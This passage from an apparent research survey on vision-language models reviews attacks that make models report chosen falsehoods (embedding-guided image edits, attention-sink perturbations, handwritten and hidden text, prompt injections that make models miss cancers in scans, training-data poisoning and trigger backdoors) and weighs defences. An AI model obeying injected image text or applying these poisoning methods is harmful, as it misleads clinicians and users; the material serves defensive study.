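*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) removed that limit. Its program takes a photograph and an object that is absent from it, and produces a natural-looking version of the photograph in which the model reports the object. In the main example, the photograph shows a banana on a plate, and several models correctly answer that there is no knife. The program redraws the banana so that its stem resembles the edge of a knife, and all the models then answer that there is one.

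Most of the earlier attacks changed pixel values directly. This program instead changes c, the photograph's CLIP embedding, to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = L_adv + λ_clip · L_clip + λ_reg · L_reg

L_adv = −log P( "Yes" | x, Π(c) )

L_clip = average over j of cos( c, t_j )

L_reg = ‖ c − c_0 ‖²

Here x is a question such as "Do you see a knife in the image?" and Π is a small network that converts the embedding into visual tokens for the model under attack. Each t_j is the CLIP embedding of a text about the object, such as "a photo of a knife", and c_0 is the embedding of the original photograph. The two λ values weight the second and third terms.

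The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to answer yes. If it were the only term, an embedding that describes a knife could be enough. The second term penalises such embeddings, and the third penalises large departures from the original photograph. The program therefore has to find features that the model treats as signs of a knife but that CLIP doesn't match strongly with the word "knife".

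An image generator then redraws the photograph, starting from a partly scrambled version of the original and using c as a guide. The program discards any picture in which an object detector finds a knife. It counts a remaining picture as a success only if the model answers yes when shown the picture.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues tried ten everyday objects. For each one, they searched photographs that didn't contain the object, took the 1,000 that CLIP rated closest to its name, and removed those that already misled the model. The program succeeded with 2,816 of the remaining 9,423 photographs (29.9%) on Qwen2.5-VL. The rates were 28.1% on LLaVA-1.6 and 32.4% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The program also succeeded with 39% of 784 photographs chosen without regard to their similarity to the target, although the researchers allowed larger changes in that test.

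They also report a success rate of about 0.1% for DASH, but the comparison is of little use. They couldn't search the web collection that Augustin and colleagues designed DASH for, so they ran it on 118,000 photographs from COCO. The percentages also measure different things, since 29.9% is the share of photographs that the program edited successfully, while 0.1% is the share of an existing collection that DASH retrieved and found misleading.

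A success means little if the picture actually contains the object, such as a knife, so forty people looked at samples of the finished pictures and said whether they could see it. They said it was absent in 89% of responses to the pictures made for LLaVA-1.6 and 86.3% of responses to those made for Qwen2.5-VL. Some of the remaining responses were probably mistakes, since the same people overlooked the object in about 9% of responses to control pictures that did contain it.

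The pictures also misled models that the program had never queried. Of those made for Qwen2.5-VL, 66.5% misled GPT-4o and 58.6% misled Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the most pessimistic reading of the human responses, the object was present in 13.7% of the pictures, but GPT-4o would still have reported an absent object in more than half. GPT-4o might have misread a few of these even before the edit, because the researchers had screened the originals with Qwen2.5-VL.

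This is a high rate for an attack developed on one model. When Yuan and colleagues used a single encoder, their pixel attack succeeded only 14% of the time on commercial models. But success was easier to achieve in the GHOST test, which required only a "yes" to a question about one object. Yazdan Parast and colleagues didn't test whether the models would mention the knife in a free description. It probably also helped that the knife-like stem is a visible feature of the picture. Any competent encoder will pass it on, whereas a pattern of tiny pixel changes may affect only encoders like the one used to create it.

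The best evidence that these chosen errors resemble ordinary ones comes from retraining. Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on pictures made to mislead it, mixed with generated pictures that did contain the objects. The retrained model wrongly reported the object in 7.0% of the pictures made to mislead LLaVA-1.6, down from 52.6%. Its score on POPE, a test of ordinary hallucination, rose from 88.5 to 90.7. The researchers call this a "small toy setup", and the gain on POPE is modest, but training on deliberately misleading pictures would probably not reduce ordinary errors if the two kinds of error had nothing in common. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) also reduced ordinary errors by training on pictures they had edited to make a model's own mistakes true.

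### Increasing invention without choosing it

An attacker can also make a model invent more without choosing what it invents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mirage in the Eyes* by exploiting attention sinks, which are tokens that receive very high attention from the words that follow them, though they often carry little meaning. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, up to 73.5% of the sinks were tokens such as punctuation marks and articles.

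The researchers found that the text after a sink matched the picture less well than the text before it. They trace this to the example answers used to train the models, which tend to begin with what is visible and end with remarks about the atmosphere or the likely background. The models learn the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a sink marks the transition and gathers a partial summary of the picture and the question. The later words would then rely on that summary and draw little on the picture. In support, they found that the sinks' internal numbers were closer to the average of the whole input than those of other words, though the summary itself remains a hypothesis.

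Their attack is meant to create more sinks. At each step, a program has the model describe the altered image and picks the word that most resembles the average of the input. It then changes the pixels so that later words attend more to that word, and so that the word takes in more of the supposed summary. The attacker doesn't specify a false object or sentence. In one example, the description of a man with a bowl of cereal gradually turned into one of a woman holding a cereal box.

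On models with no added remedy for hallucination, the largest increases were 10.90 percentage points in the share of sentences containing a hallucination and 12.74 points in the share of hallucinated words. Both occurred when images made for LLaVA-1.5 were shown to another open model, Shikra, whose share of such sentences rose from 53.0% to 63.9%. Most of the other effects were much smaller. In the main test with full access, the share of sentences containing a hallucination rose by an average of 3.7 points across four models and three perturbation budgets. On unaltered pictures, 53% to 63% of these models' sentences already contained an error.

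In the same test, random noise of the same size changed the share of faulty sentences by between −2.6 and +5.2 points, with an average close to zero. The attack raised the share in all twelve combinations of model and budget, so its effect is probably real, but a single rise of five points could easily be chance. The results on commercial models are therefore weak evidence. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 points on GPT-4o mini and 5.3 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but random noise alone had raised it by 5.3 points on one of the open models.

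The attack still raised error rates when existing remedies were in use. OPERA, which discourages a model from relying on attention sinks as it writes, reduced MiniGPT-4's share of faulty sentences from 58.1% to 43.7% on unaltered pictures. On attacked pictures, the share with OPERA rose as high as 60.8%, which cancelled the benefit. With four other remedies, the largest increases ranged from 4 to 11 points. A remedy can therefore reduce a model's ordinary errors and still fail when someone deliberately provokes errors of the same kind.

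### Hiding an object

In object concealment, the attacker chooses what disappears from the description, but what replaces it may depend on the model. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, compared several ways of hiding one object from three older open models. The crudest covers the object with a mask. Another, called VIP, changes the pixels so that the encoder largely ignores that part of the picture. Their own method changes the pixels so that the encoder's output for the object resembles its output for the background.

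All three methods usually kept the object out of the caption. On InstructBLIP, with photographs from ImageNet, masking always worked, VIP worked 93% of the time and the background method 92%. They differed in how they affected the rest of the caption. Given an image of a person near some pigeons and a park bench, a model under VIP no longer mentioned the person, but it added a fire hydrant and described the scene as an abstract painting. When Guesmi and Shafique blurred or masked chickens beside a fence, the model reported dogs or cows.

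They argue that the language model fills gaps in the visual information with guesses. For InstructBLIP, they report that 59% of the objects named after masking had no support in the picture, compared with 43% after VIP and 19% after the background method. However, these percentages may not measure invention. The paper also reports the share of the original caption's objects that were still named after each attack. In 23 of 24 results, that share and the share of unsupported objects add up to exactly 1, which separate measurements would hardly ever do. The unsupported share may have been calculated by subtracting the other share from 1. If so, the numbers show that crude removal disturbs the rest of the caption more, and the claim that it causes invention rests mainly on the examples.

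The background method doesn't always avoid invention either. In a picture of a coral reef, the hidden object became a sea urchin. Guesmi and Shafique treat this as a mild failure because a sea urchin suits the scene, but a reader would be less likely to question a sea urchin there than a fire hydrant. Their method also needed full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 0.2 of the full pixel range, about three times the usual budget in the transfer tests.

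The tenant might only need to conceal the dog. A caption that omits the dog isn't false, but answering "no" to "Is there a dog?" would be. If the model then reports a cushion or a cat in the dog's place, the attacker chose the dog's absence, but the model's ordinary tendency to err produced the replacement.

### Which differences survive

The clearest of the five differences between ordinary and targeted hallucination was that an attacker chooses the false content. That difference still holds, but it describes what a person did, not necessarily a different kind of failure in the model. A model shown a photograph of beads gives the same false answer, "leopard", whether someone uploaded the photograph innocently or deliberately picked it from a list. Some deliberate attacks also do not involve a chosen falsehood, as the example of the woman with the cereal box shows.

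Someone can also still gain from the error. The model's answer about the beads is harmless in a photo album, but it could support a fraudulent insurance claim for a leopard-skin coat. Neither the pixels nor the wording of the answer would reveal the fraud, and a program that looks for altered pixels would miss it because nobody altered the photograph.

Reproducibility separates targeted hallucination from ordinary error less clearly than it first appeared to. DASH can find dozens of similar photographs that cause the same ordinary error, often in several models, so someone can produce that error on demand. A targeted attack still has an advantage when the photograph is fixed in advance. GHOST could edit roughly three in ten of the photographs it received, and Zhang and colleagues' pixel attack on Qwen3-VL fully replaced the source in a larger share.

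How well an error fits the scene is poor evidence of whether it was deliberately induced. Augustin and colleagues found that models reported dams in unaltered pictures of comic frogs, an ordinary error that doesn't fit the scene at all. GHOST induced a model to report a knife beside a banana, which is a plausible place for one.

The remaining difference was that accuracy seemed to predict ordinary errors but not resistance to attack. However, accuracy predicts ordinary errors only on the kinds of question that the accuracy test includes. Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemma-3-27B both recognised 98.8% of the objects present in the unaltered *PVFH-Bench* photographs, but Qwen3.5-Plus answered 74.8% of the questions about assumed lookalikes correctly and Gemma-3-27B only 28.3%. Pixel attacks support the difference better, since OPERA's improvement on ordinary pictures disappeared under attack. But the GHOST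 retraining improved both ordinary accuracy and resistance to the edited pictures. How far accuracy and resistance go together seems to depend on whether the attack exploits a mistake that the model also makes on ordinary pictures.

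## Experiments that plant the falsehood through text or training data

A tenant who wants a model to report a dog as a cat could write "cat" on a piece of paper and photograph it next to the dog, without using a program or having access to the model. Someone who can influence the training data doesn't need such a photograph, because they can train the model to call dogs cats before anyone uses it.

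### Why a written word can outweigh the object

CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Reading the words in a picture, such as the name on a shopfront, would have helped because captions probably often repeat them. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, cite earlier findings that CLIP's encoder partly merges the written name of a thing with the thing itself. The language model may therefore respond to the word "cat" on a piece of paper somewhat as it would to a picture of a cat.

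Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, showed how strongly printed words can affect such an encoder. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether various objects were present in pictures. When they also printed each question in a white strip below the picture, accuracy fell from 84% to 64%, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 62% to 82%. A blank strip had no effect. Printing "Is there a dog in the image?" puts the word "dog" in the picture, which may explain the extra "yes" answers. The last layer of CLIP's encoder gave the strip far more attention than the rest of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder, became slightly more accurate when the question was printed.

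An error caused by a written label differs from one caused by the language prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. The models wrongly gave the expected answer in 18% to 36% of cases, depending on the model. Those errors came from the models' training, whereas a written label is part of the picture, so a model that relies more on the picture and less on its expectations may still report what the label says.

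The meaning of the text matters much more than its appearance. Lu and colleagues took 600 pictures with misleading text and edited only the text. Two open models answered 57% of questions correctly with the original text, 65% after changes to its appearance, such as blurring or rotation, and 87% after changes that altered or removed its meaning. Without any planted text, they answered 89% correctly. In another test, words unrelated to the question did little harm. A note that reads "cat" should therefore matter when the landlord asks about the animal, but much less when the question is about the sofa's colour.

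### Handwritten notes and false signs

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". As a control, they made a copy of each of the 1,162 pictures with the writing covered in the note's colour. They then asked each model to choose between the object and the written word.

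Every multimodal model scored at least 97% with the writing covered. When the writing was visible, GPT-4o scored 96.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 91.1% and GPT-4o mini 84.7%. Some small open models did far worse, with Gemma 3 12B scoring 52.0% and an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 39.5%. Since the two versions of each picture differed only in the writing, the writing must have caused the drop. Almost every error was the chosen falsehood, because the question offered only one wrong answer. But offering that answer made the attack easier, and the test doesn't show how often a model would give it in a free description.

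A large language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. All the LLaVA models in the test use the same CLIP encoder, which by itself matched only 34% of the pictures to the object's name rather than the written word. The largest LLaVA, with 34 billion parameters, still answered 85% correctly, so the encoder's output must have contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

High scores on this test don't show that a model resists misleading text in general. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 mini scored 99% on the sticky-note pictures but only 55% on a set where a multimodal model had devised misleading text for each picture. Accuracy on that set rose to 77% when the researchers replaced text likely to influence the answer with irrelevant words, so the planted text accounted for at least 22 percentage points of the errors. Some of the questions in that set may also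 have been harder.

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether false text moves answers towards a chosen falsehood or just makes them less accurate. They used an AI image editor to rewrite the signs in photographs of 5,111 scenes, then asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the photographs had been taken. When the signs suggested the wrong place, the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km, but only 6.5% to 20.1% of answers, depending on the model, fell within 50 km of the planted place.

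Signs naming the wrong place increased the average error by 1,577 km compared with versions of the same scenes without the text. Signs with unrelated text, which did not indicate any place, still increased it by 959 km. Much of the added error was therefore untargeted. The share of answers near the planted place may be an underestimate, because Li and colleagues used the first match that a map service gave for each name, and a model may have given coordinates for a different place with the same name. The models also had to give coordinates without reasoning first.

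Ignoring all text would not solve the problem, because all 20 models located the original photographs more accurately than versions with the text removed. Photographs whose signs identified a specific place gave the best results with true text and the largest losses in accuracy with false text.

### Hidden text in medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden text could make models overlook cancer. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone slips into a model's input to change its answer. The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three patients for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, endoscopy, photographs of melanoma, and stained tissue.

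Researchers asked each model to describe the image in a fixed format, and added text meant to make it report no disease. They put this text in the typed request, in the image itself or in another image sent just before it. Text in images was easy to read, very small or almost the same colour as the background. A physician then checked whether each answer missed the lesion. The researchers ran 594 attacks in total.

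| Model | Lesions missed without added text | Lesions missed with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These rates combine all the placements, not only hidden text in the image. Text in an earlier image did less harm than text in the request or in the image itself. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text was about as harmful as plainly visible text. With faint text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of lesions and Claude 3 Opus missed 14%. Claude 3 Opus probably couldn't read the faint text, since its rate was lower than without any attack.

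The study shows that the attack can work, but 18 patients are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds. Every image showed an obvious cancer, so the experiment couldn't test whether text can make a model report disease in a healthy patient. The four models tested date from 2024. An attacker would also need access to the images before they reach the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it at an outside imaging practice, from an unprotected disc or through a malicious browser extension.

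In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, a follow-up on surgical video, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested false reports in both directions. They overlaid 100 short clips with false status messages that looked like a monitoring system's output. When the message stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A message in only the first or last frame lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71–73%.

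On ten clips without bleeding, a message reporting bleeding cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. On ten clips with bleeding, a message denying it cut o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%. A version disguised as an ordinary equipment readout lowered accuracy just as much, and surgeons could easily mistake it for part of the display.

### Is it still hallucination?

If a model calls a clock a taxi because a note in the picture reads "taxi", the answer fits the definition of targeted hallucination, since it is a false statement about the image and someone chose the falsehood. An answer that describes a clock and a note reading "taxi" is correct.

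"Hallucination" is a less accurate term when the text is an instruction, because the model may detect the lesion and leave it out as instructed. Two findings in the oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues suggest that this happened. Some answers stated that the model had ignored the pathologies as instructed, and the researchers didn't count these answers as harmful. A reminder to follow high ethical standards also cut the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, although it didn't clearly reduce it on the other three models. The reminder added no visual information, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably detected many of the lesions that it failed to report.

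The surgical study offers some evidence of a visual failure. Zhang and colleagues had the models judge the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. With the false message on screen, o4-mini-high judged the amount correctly only 33% of the time, down from 73%. They conclude that the text disrupts perception as well as the final answer. But the model wrote those judgements with the message in view and may have made them fit it, so they don't show what information the encoder passed on.

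"Hallucination" is therefore a reasonable word for the effect of a false label, but "prompt injection" is more accurate when the model follows an instruction. Both mislead a doctor who reads only the answer, but the distinction matters for prevention. If a model detects the lesion and still calls the organ healthy, the fix is to make it distinguish the user's request from text in the picture, not to improve its vision.

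### Teaching a model the wrong name

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to teach it something the attacker wants. The simplest way to make a model call dogs cats is to add photographs of dogs captioned as cats, but anyone who checked the data would notice the mismatch. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by starting with a photograph of a cat and a correct caption. It then altered the photograph slightly, as in a representation-space attack, so that the vision encoder's output resembled its output for a photograph of a dog.

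A person still sees a cat with a caption about a cat, but the language model receives numbers typical of a dog. Training on such pairs teaches the language model to respond to those numbers with the word "cat". When a user later submits an ordinary dog photograph, which the attacker has not altered, the encoder produces similar numbers and the model reports a cat.

Xu and colleagues taught LLaVA-1.5 to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden and a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. They counted an answer as a success only if it named the false subject and didn't name the true one. Adding 50 poisoned examples to 3,500 ordinary ones produced success rates above 95% for Trump and above 80% for the warning light. Scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem.

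The attack can also teach a model a false judgement. In one task, the poisoned model described junk food as healthy. In a similar task, the aim was to make the model describe video games as good for physical health. Those results are harder to interpret because the unpoisoned model already did so for about half of the pictures.

Poisoned examples made with other models also worked on LLaVA-1.5, though less well. The training set was small, and the study doesn't show whether 50 poisoned examples would be enough in a much larger one. At the same proportion, a set of 100,000 examples would require more than 1,400 poisoned ones. The encoder also stayed fixed during training. If a developer retrained it too, the altered cats might stop resembling dogs.

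A newer attack targets a different stage of training, direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, developers show a model two answers to the same question and train it to favour the better one, often to reduce hallucinations. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, altered only the images in this data, and the preferred answer really was the better one.

Their method starts from M, the model's average preference for the correct answer over the false one on the pictures the attacker cares about:

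M(θ) = average of [ s_θ(correct answer) − s_θ(false answer) ]

M(θ′) ≈ M(θ) − η · g_M · ( g_clean + g_poison )

The score s is the answer's log-probability, adjusted for length. The model's weights are θ before a training step of size η and θ′ after it. The gradient g_M describes how M changes with the weights, and g_clean and g_poison describe how the training loss changes with them on ordinary and poisoned examples. The attacker can't change g_clean, so a program alters the poisoned images until g_poison points in nearly the same direction as g_M, so that training on them lowers M. Once M falls below zero, the model on average favours the false answer.

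In the best case, this produced the false answer 98% of the time with 2% of the preference data poisoned. Jian and Yang also used the Trump and Biden task, and wanted the model to keep identifying Biden correctly. Their attack's main advance is that it works at a stage meant to make models more truthful, and the attacker doesn't have to write misleading answers or mark the worse answer as better. It isn't clearly more efficient than the 2024 attack, which needed a similar share of poisoned data. It also assumes that the attacker has the weights the developer starts from, which is realistic only for open models.

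### Falsehoods that wait for a trigger

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's answer only when a trigger is present. This makes it harder to notice than an attack that makes the model call every dog a cat, which users would soon report. The training data pairs ordinary examples with correct answers and examples containing the trigger with the attacker's answer, and the model learns both patterns.

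A backdoor's trigger may be a small patch added to the picture. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes two such attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, which insert a set phrase into an otherwise normal caption. In its experiments, 10% of the training examples were poisoned by default. The trigger can also be an ordinary object. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), a surfboard in the picture makes the model add a fixed phrase to its caption. Someone who knew of a backdoor like this would only have to place the right object in the scene.

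These examples show that someone can control when a model produces chosen words. But a backdoor causes a targeted hallucination only if those words misdescribe the image, as when the model outputs "a cat on a sofa" for a picture of a dog.

The attacks also differ in how much of the training the attacker must control. TrojVLM, VLOOD and the surfboard attack use special training objectives, so the attacker has to train the model and then persuade others to use it. *CBV* (2026) assumes that the attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset for developers to download, without knowing which model they will train.

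Backdoors can also affect answers when the trigger is absent, and the resulting errors can look like ordinary hallucinations. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluProbe* that seeing the attacker's word repeatedly in training strengthens the model's language prior towards it. Clear pictures usually hide this effect. When the researchers weakened the visual evidence with noise and amplified the resulting errors, backdoored models tended to repeat the attacker's word across many pictures, while ordinary models produced a wider mix of false words. The researchers used this difference to detect backdoored models with more than 90% accuracy.

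### How the routes compare

| Route | What the attacker must control | Who receives the false answer | Could a person notice? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | The image file, plus a suitable open model or encoder | Anyone who submits that image | Unlikely with very small changes, uncertain with larger ones | As long as the alteration survives in the image |
| Text in the picture | The scene or the image | Anyone who submits that image to a susceptible model | Usually, unless the text is faint, tiny or disguised | As long as the text stays readable |
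| Poisoned training data | A small share of the training examples | Anyone who asks about the chosen subject | Hard to see in the data, easier in the answers | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Backdoor | Training examples or the whole training process, plus the trigger | Anyone whose picture contains the trigger | Hard to see in normal use | Until the developer removes the backdoor or replaces the model |

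Putting a written note in the photograph is by far the easiest method for the tenant. The landlord would see it by looking at the photograph, but not by reading only the model's report. The tenant can also test different wordings on several models and use one that works. Altered pixels are harder to see, but altering them requires technical skill, and ordinary compression may weaken the changes.

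Poisoning would be a poor way to deceive one landlord, because it would affect every user with a dog. It is better suited to a subject that few users can check. Many drivers ask about a warning light because they don't know what it means, so they have little reason to doubt a wrong answer. Asking the same model again with a new photograph wouldn't help, since the error is in the model.

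## Trials of detection and defence

A user could defend against targeted hallucination by using software to clean each image before the model processes it, choosing a model whose encoder is harder to mislead, or having a program flag suspicious answers. A good defence should reduce induced falsehoods without adding ordinary errors or making answers about unaltered images less accurate. Few trials measure all of this, and most use attacks that were not designed to get around the defence.

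### Cleaning the image

Pixel attacks rely on many small changes acting together, so software that slightly disturbs those changes might break the attack and still leave a recognisable picture. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods against three transfer attacks on 100 pairs of pictures, again counting a similarity score of at least 0.5 as a successful attack. The table gives the average success rate on six commercial models, in per cent.

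| Cleaning method | What it does | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels | Rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimisation | Smooths abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
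| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with a trained network | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median filtering | Replaces each value with the middle value of a 3 by 3 block | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | Re-estimates each pixel from its surroundings with a trained network | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

These figures can only be compared with one another, because the 100 pairs were easier than the set of 1,000. The newest attack achieved 85.5% on the 100 pairs without cleaning, compared with 75.0% on the 1,000.

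Even after cleaning with DISCO, the newest attack succeeded almost as often as M-Attack-V2 did without cleaning. DISCO removed 31% of the newest attack's successes and 53% of M-Attack-V2's. The newest attack varies brightness and colour during its search, which may also help its images survive cleaning. DISCO, median filtering and ComDefend performed too similarly to rank, since all the answers concern the same 100 pairs.

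Rounding the colours is a plausible defence, but it can achieve little. The 16 levels are 17 apart, and in three of Jia and colleagues' example images a typical colour value had changed by about 7. If the original values are spread evenly between the levels, a change of 7 makes about 41% of them round to the next level, while the rest round to the same level as before. The alteration becomes coarser, because each value that moves now differs by 17, but the average change is still 7.

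In a smaller trial, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cleaned 50 images altered with their own attack, VISTA, and used the looser threshold of 0.3. On GPT-5, the success rate was 94% without cleaning, 90% to 96% after JPEG compression at three quality settings, 64% after median filtering and 56% after averaging neighbouring pixels. On GPT-4o, median filtering lowered the rate from 96% to 78%, and averaging lowered it to 62%. Adding random noise lowered the rate to 68% on both models. With so few images, some of these figures could be off by up to 14 percentage points, but smoothing appeared to work better than JPEG compression in both trials.

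JPEG compression weakened the attack in *Attention Hijacking* more, perhaps because the researchers had fitted the attack images to a single open model. Images made to work on several encoders may depend less on the fine detail that JPEG discards.

Neither cleaning trial reports how cleaning affects answers about unaltered pictures. There is reason to expect it to make them less accurate, because Xu and colleagues found in *Beyond Language Priors* that noise and lower resolution increased ordinary hallucination. Smoothing probably matters little when the question is whether a large animal is a dog, but much more when the answer depends on a chart label or a small object.

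Filtering could also help detect altered photographs. A program could run the same question through the model before and after filtering a photograph, and flag the photograph if the answer changes. In Jia and colleagues' trial, at least 29% of the newest attack's successes no longer met the threshold after median filtering, so this check might have exposed some of them. The check would also flag unaltered pictures whose answers depend on detail that the filter removes.

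An attacker who knows which filter the landlord uses can include that filter in the search, so that the picture resembles the target after filtering. Neither team reports testing this, so their success rates after cleaning are lower bounds on what an informed attacker could achieve. Cleaning leaves a poisoned model unchanged, and it would do little against a readable note beside the dog or a banana redrawn to resemble a knife, since both remain visible in the cleaned picture.

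### Hardening the encoder

A developer can instead train the encoder to resist small pixel changes. In adversarial training, a program attacks the network during training and adjusts the weights to withstand the attack. FARE, a method that Schlarmann, Hein and two colleagues published in 2024, does this for CLIP's encoder by looking for weights that minimise

average over v of max_δ ‖ φ(v + δ) − φ₀(v) ‖², where |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

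Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy in training. For each picture v, the program searches for the alteration δ that moves the copy's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the unaltered picture. It then changes the copy's weights to reduce that distance, and repeats this with new pictures and alterations. The method needs no captions or labels. Because the copy is trained to match the original encoder, a developer can put the copy into a model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model.

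This training directly counters a representation-space attack because it teaches the encoder to keep the altered dog photograph's visual tokens near those of a dog. The language model then receives roughly the tokens it would have received from the unaltered photograph. In its developers' tests on LLaVA, FARE largely stopped the targeted attacks they tried, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures.

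The trade-off between resistance and ordinary accuracy is hard to avoid. An encoder that ignores every change below a certain size also ignores real differences of that size, such as faint edges and fine textures. Weak visual features are one cause of ordinary hallucination, so a model with a hardened encoder could resist attacks better but invent more objects when no one is attacking it. By contrast, in a small experiment, retraining on GHOST's edited photographs improved both resistance and ordinary accuracy.

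The benefit is also limited to alterations like those used in training. FARE's developers trained for budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, whereas transfer attacks usually use 16/255. Even within the training budget, protection is not guaranteed, because the program's search may miss the worst alteration. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on altered digits, and it still misclassified some newly altered ones.

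For the same reason, a fair test has to let the attacker search for images using the hardened encoder itself. Images made for the original encoder may fail on the new one only because the two encoders differ. A defender who tested only those images could mistake poor transfer for real resistance.

### Remedies for ordinary hallucination

Some methods reduce ordinary hallucination by making the model rely more on the picture and less on its expectations about text. Visual contrastive decoding, a method from 2023, compares the scores for the next word when the model sees the real picture and when it sees a very noisy copy:

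corrected score(y) = (1 + λ) · score(y | picture) − λ · score(y | noisy copy)

If a word scores well even with the noisy copy, the language prior is probably the reason, so the method lowers its score. The next table applies the formula with λ = 1 and invented scores. The first two rows are for the picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and the last two are for a dog photograph whose pixels someone has altered to produce the answer "cat".

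| Possible word | Score with picture | Score with noisy copy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| six | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| cat | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correction turns "seven" into "six", as intended. For the altered photograph, it increases the lead of "cat" over "dog" from 2 points to 4, because the visual tokens support the false word and the method amplifies whatever they support. The result could be worse if the noise broke the alteration but left the dog recognisable. The noisy copy would then favour "dog", and the formula would subtract that support from the correct answer.

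Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search*, tested a different remedy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. They had noticed that a model could fail to list the objects in an attacked photograph and yet correctly report a dog when asked about the left side. Their method therefore starts by asking the model to examine the top, bottom, left and right of the picture and list what it sees. The model then writes several candidates for each sentence of its answer, and a program picks the candidate c with the highest value of

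R(c) = α · cos( list, c ) + β · CLIP( image, c )

The first term measures how closely the sentence matches the model's own list, the second is CLIP's estimate of how well the sentence matches the picture, and α and β are the weights on the two terms. The baseline used CLIP alone.

On ordinary pictures, the method raised overall POPE accuracy from 82.8% to 84.5% on Qwen2.5-VL, from 86.0% to 86.6% on Llama 3.2 Vision and from 82.7% to 84.1% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The share of captions with a false object fell by 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The method is slower because the model has to make the list first and then write several versions of every sentence.

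The researchers also used 1,000 images altered by an untargeted attack. The three models scored 1.8, 2.6 and 4.0 points above the baseline. When the attacker's search ran for 500 steps instead of 100, the gains shrank to 0.5, 0.1 and 2.7 points.

Even these gains are uncertain. Gao and colleagues state that they used four candidates per sentence, but their main scores after the 100-step attack match those listed for six candidates in another table. With four candidates, that table lists 47.7 for Qwen2.5-VL and 78.0 for Llama 3.2 Vision, the same scores as the baseline. The improvement on those two models may therefore come from having more candidates to choose from.

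Their method beat visual contrastive decoding on the attacked images, by a wider margin than on POPE. This fits the argument that a remedy for language priors protects little when the problem is in the visual input. However, the comparison doesn't show whether contrastive decoding was better or worse than using no remedy.

A targeted attack would be a harder test for the method. If the attacker has matched the photograph to a cat picture region by region, the model may list a cat in every region. The second term could make this worse, because transfer attacks commonly use CLIP as a surrogate and so raise the similarity that this term rewards. Examining regions separately should help most when the attack has matched the picture only as a whole.

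Other remedies have similar limits. The errors added by the attack on attention sinks persisted under all five existing remedies. Letting the model reason for longer also does little. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that VISTA succeeded on 60% of pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its extended thinking mode, compared with 64% in their main test.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

A program can also estimate how far to trust an answer without changing it. One common method asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. This can expose a guess, because a model that is guessing may answer "cat" once and "fox" the next time. But if an attacker has altered the dog photograph so that its visual tokens closely resemble those of a real cat photograph, the model should answer "cat" every time, and the agreement will make the falsehood look reliable. The method also misses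 stable ordinary errors, like those that Kelly and colleagues saw on every attempt.

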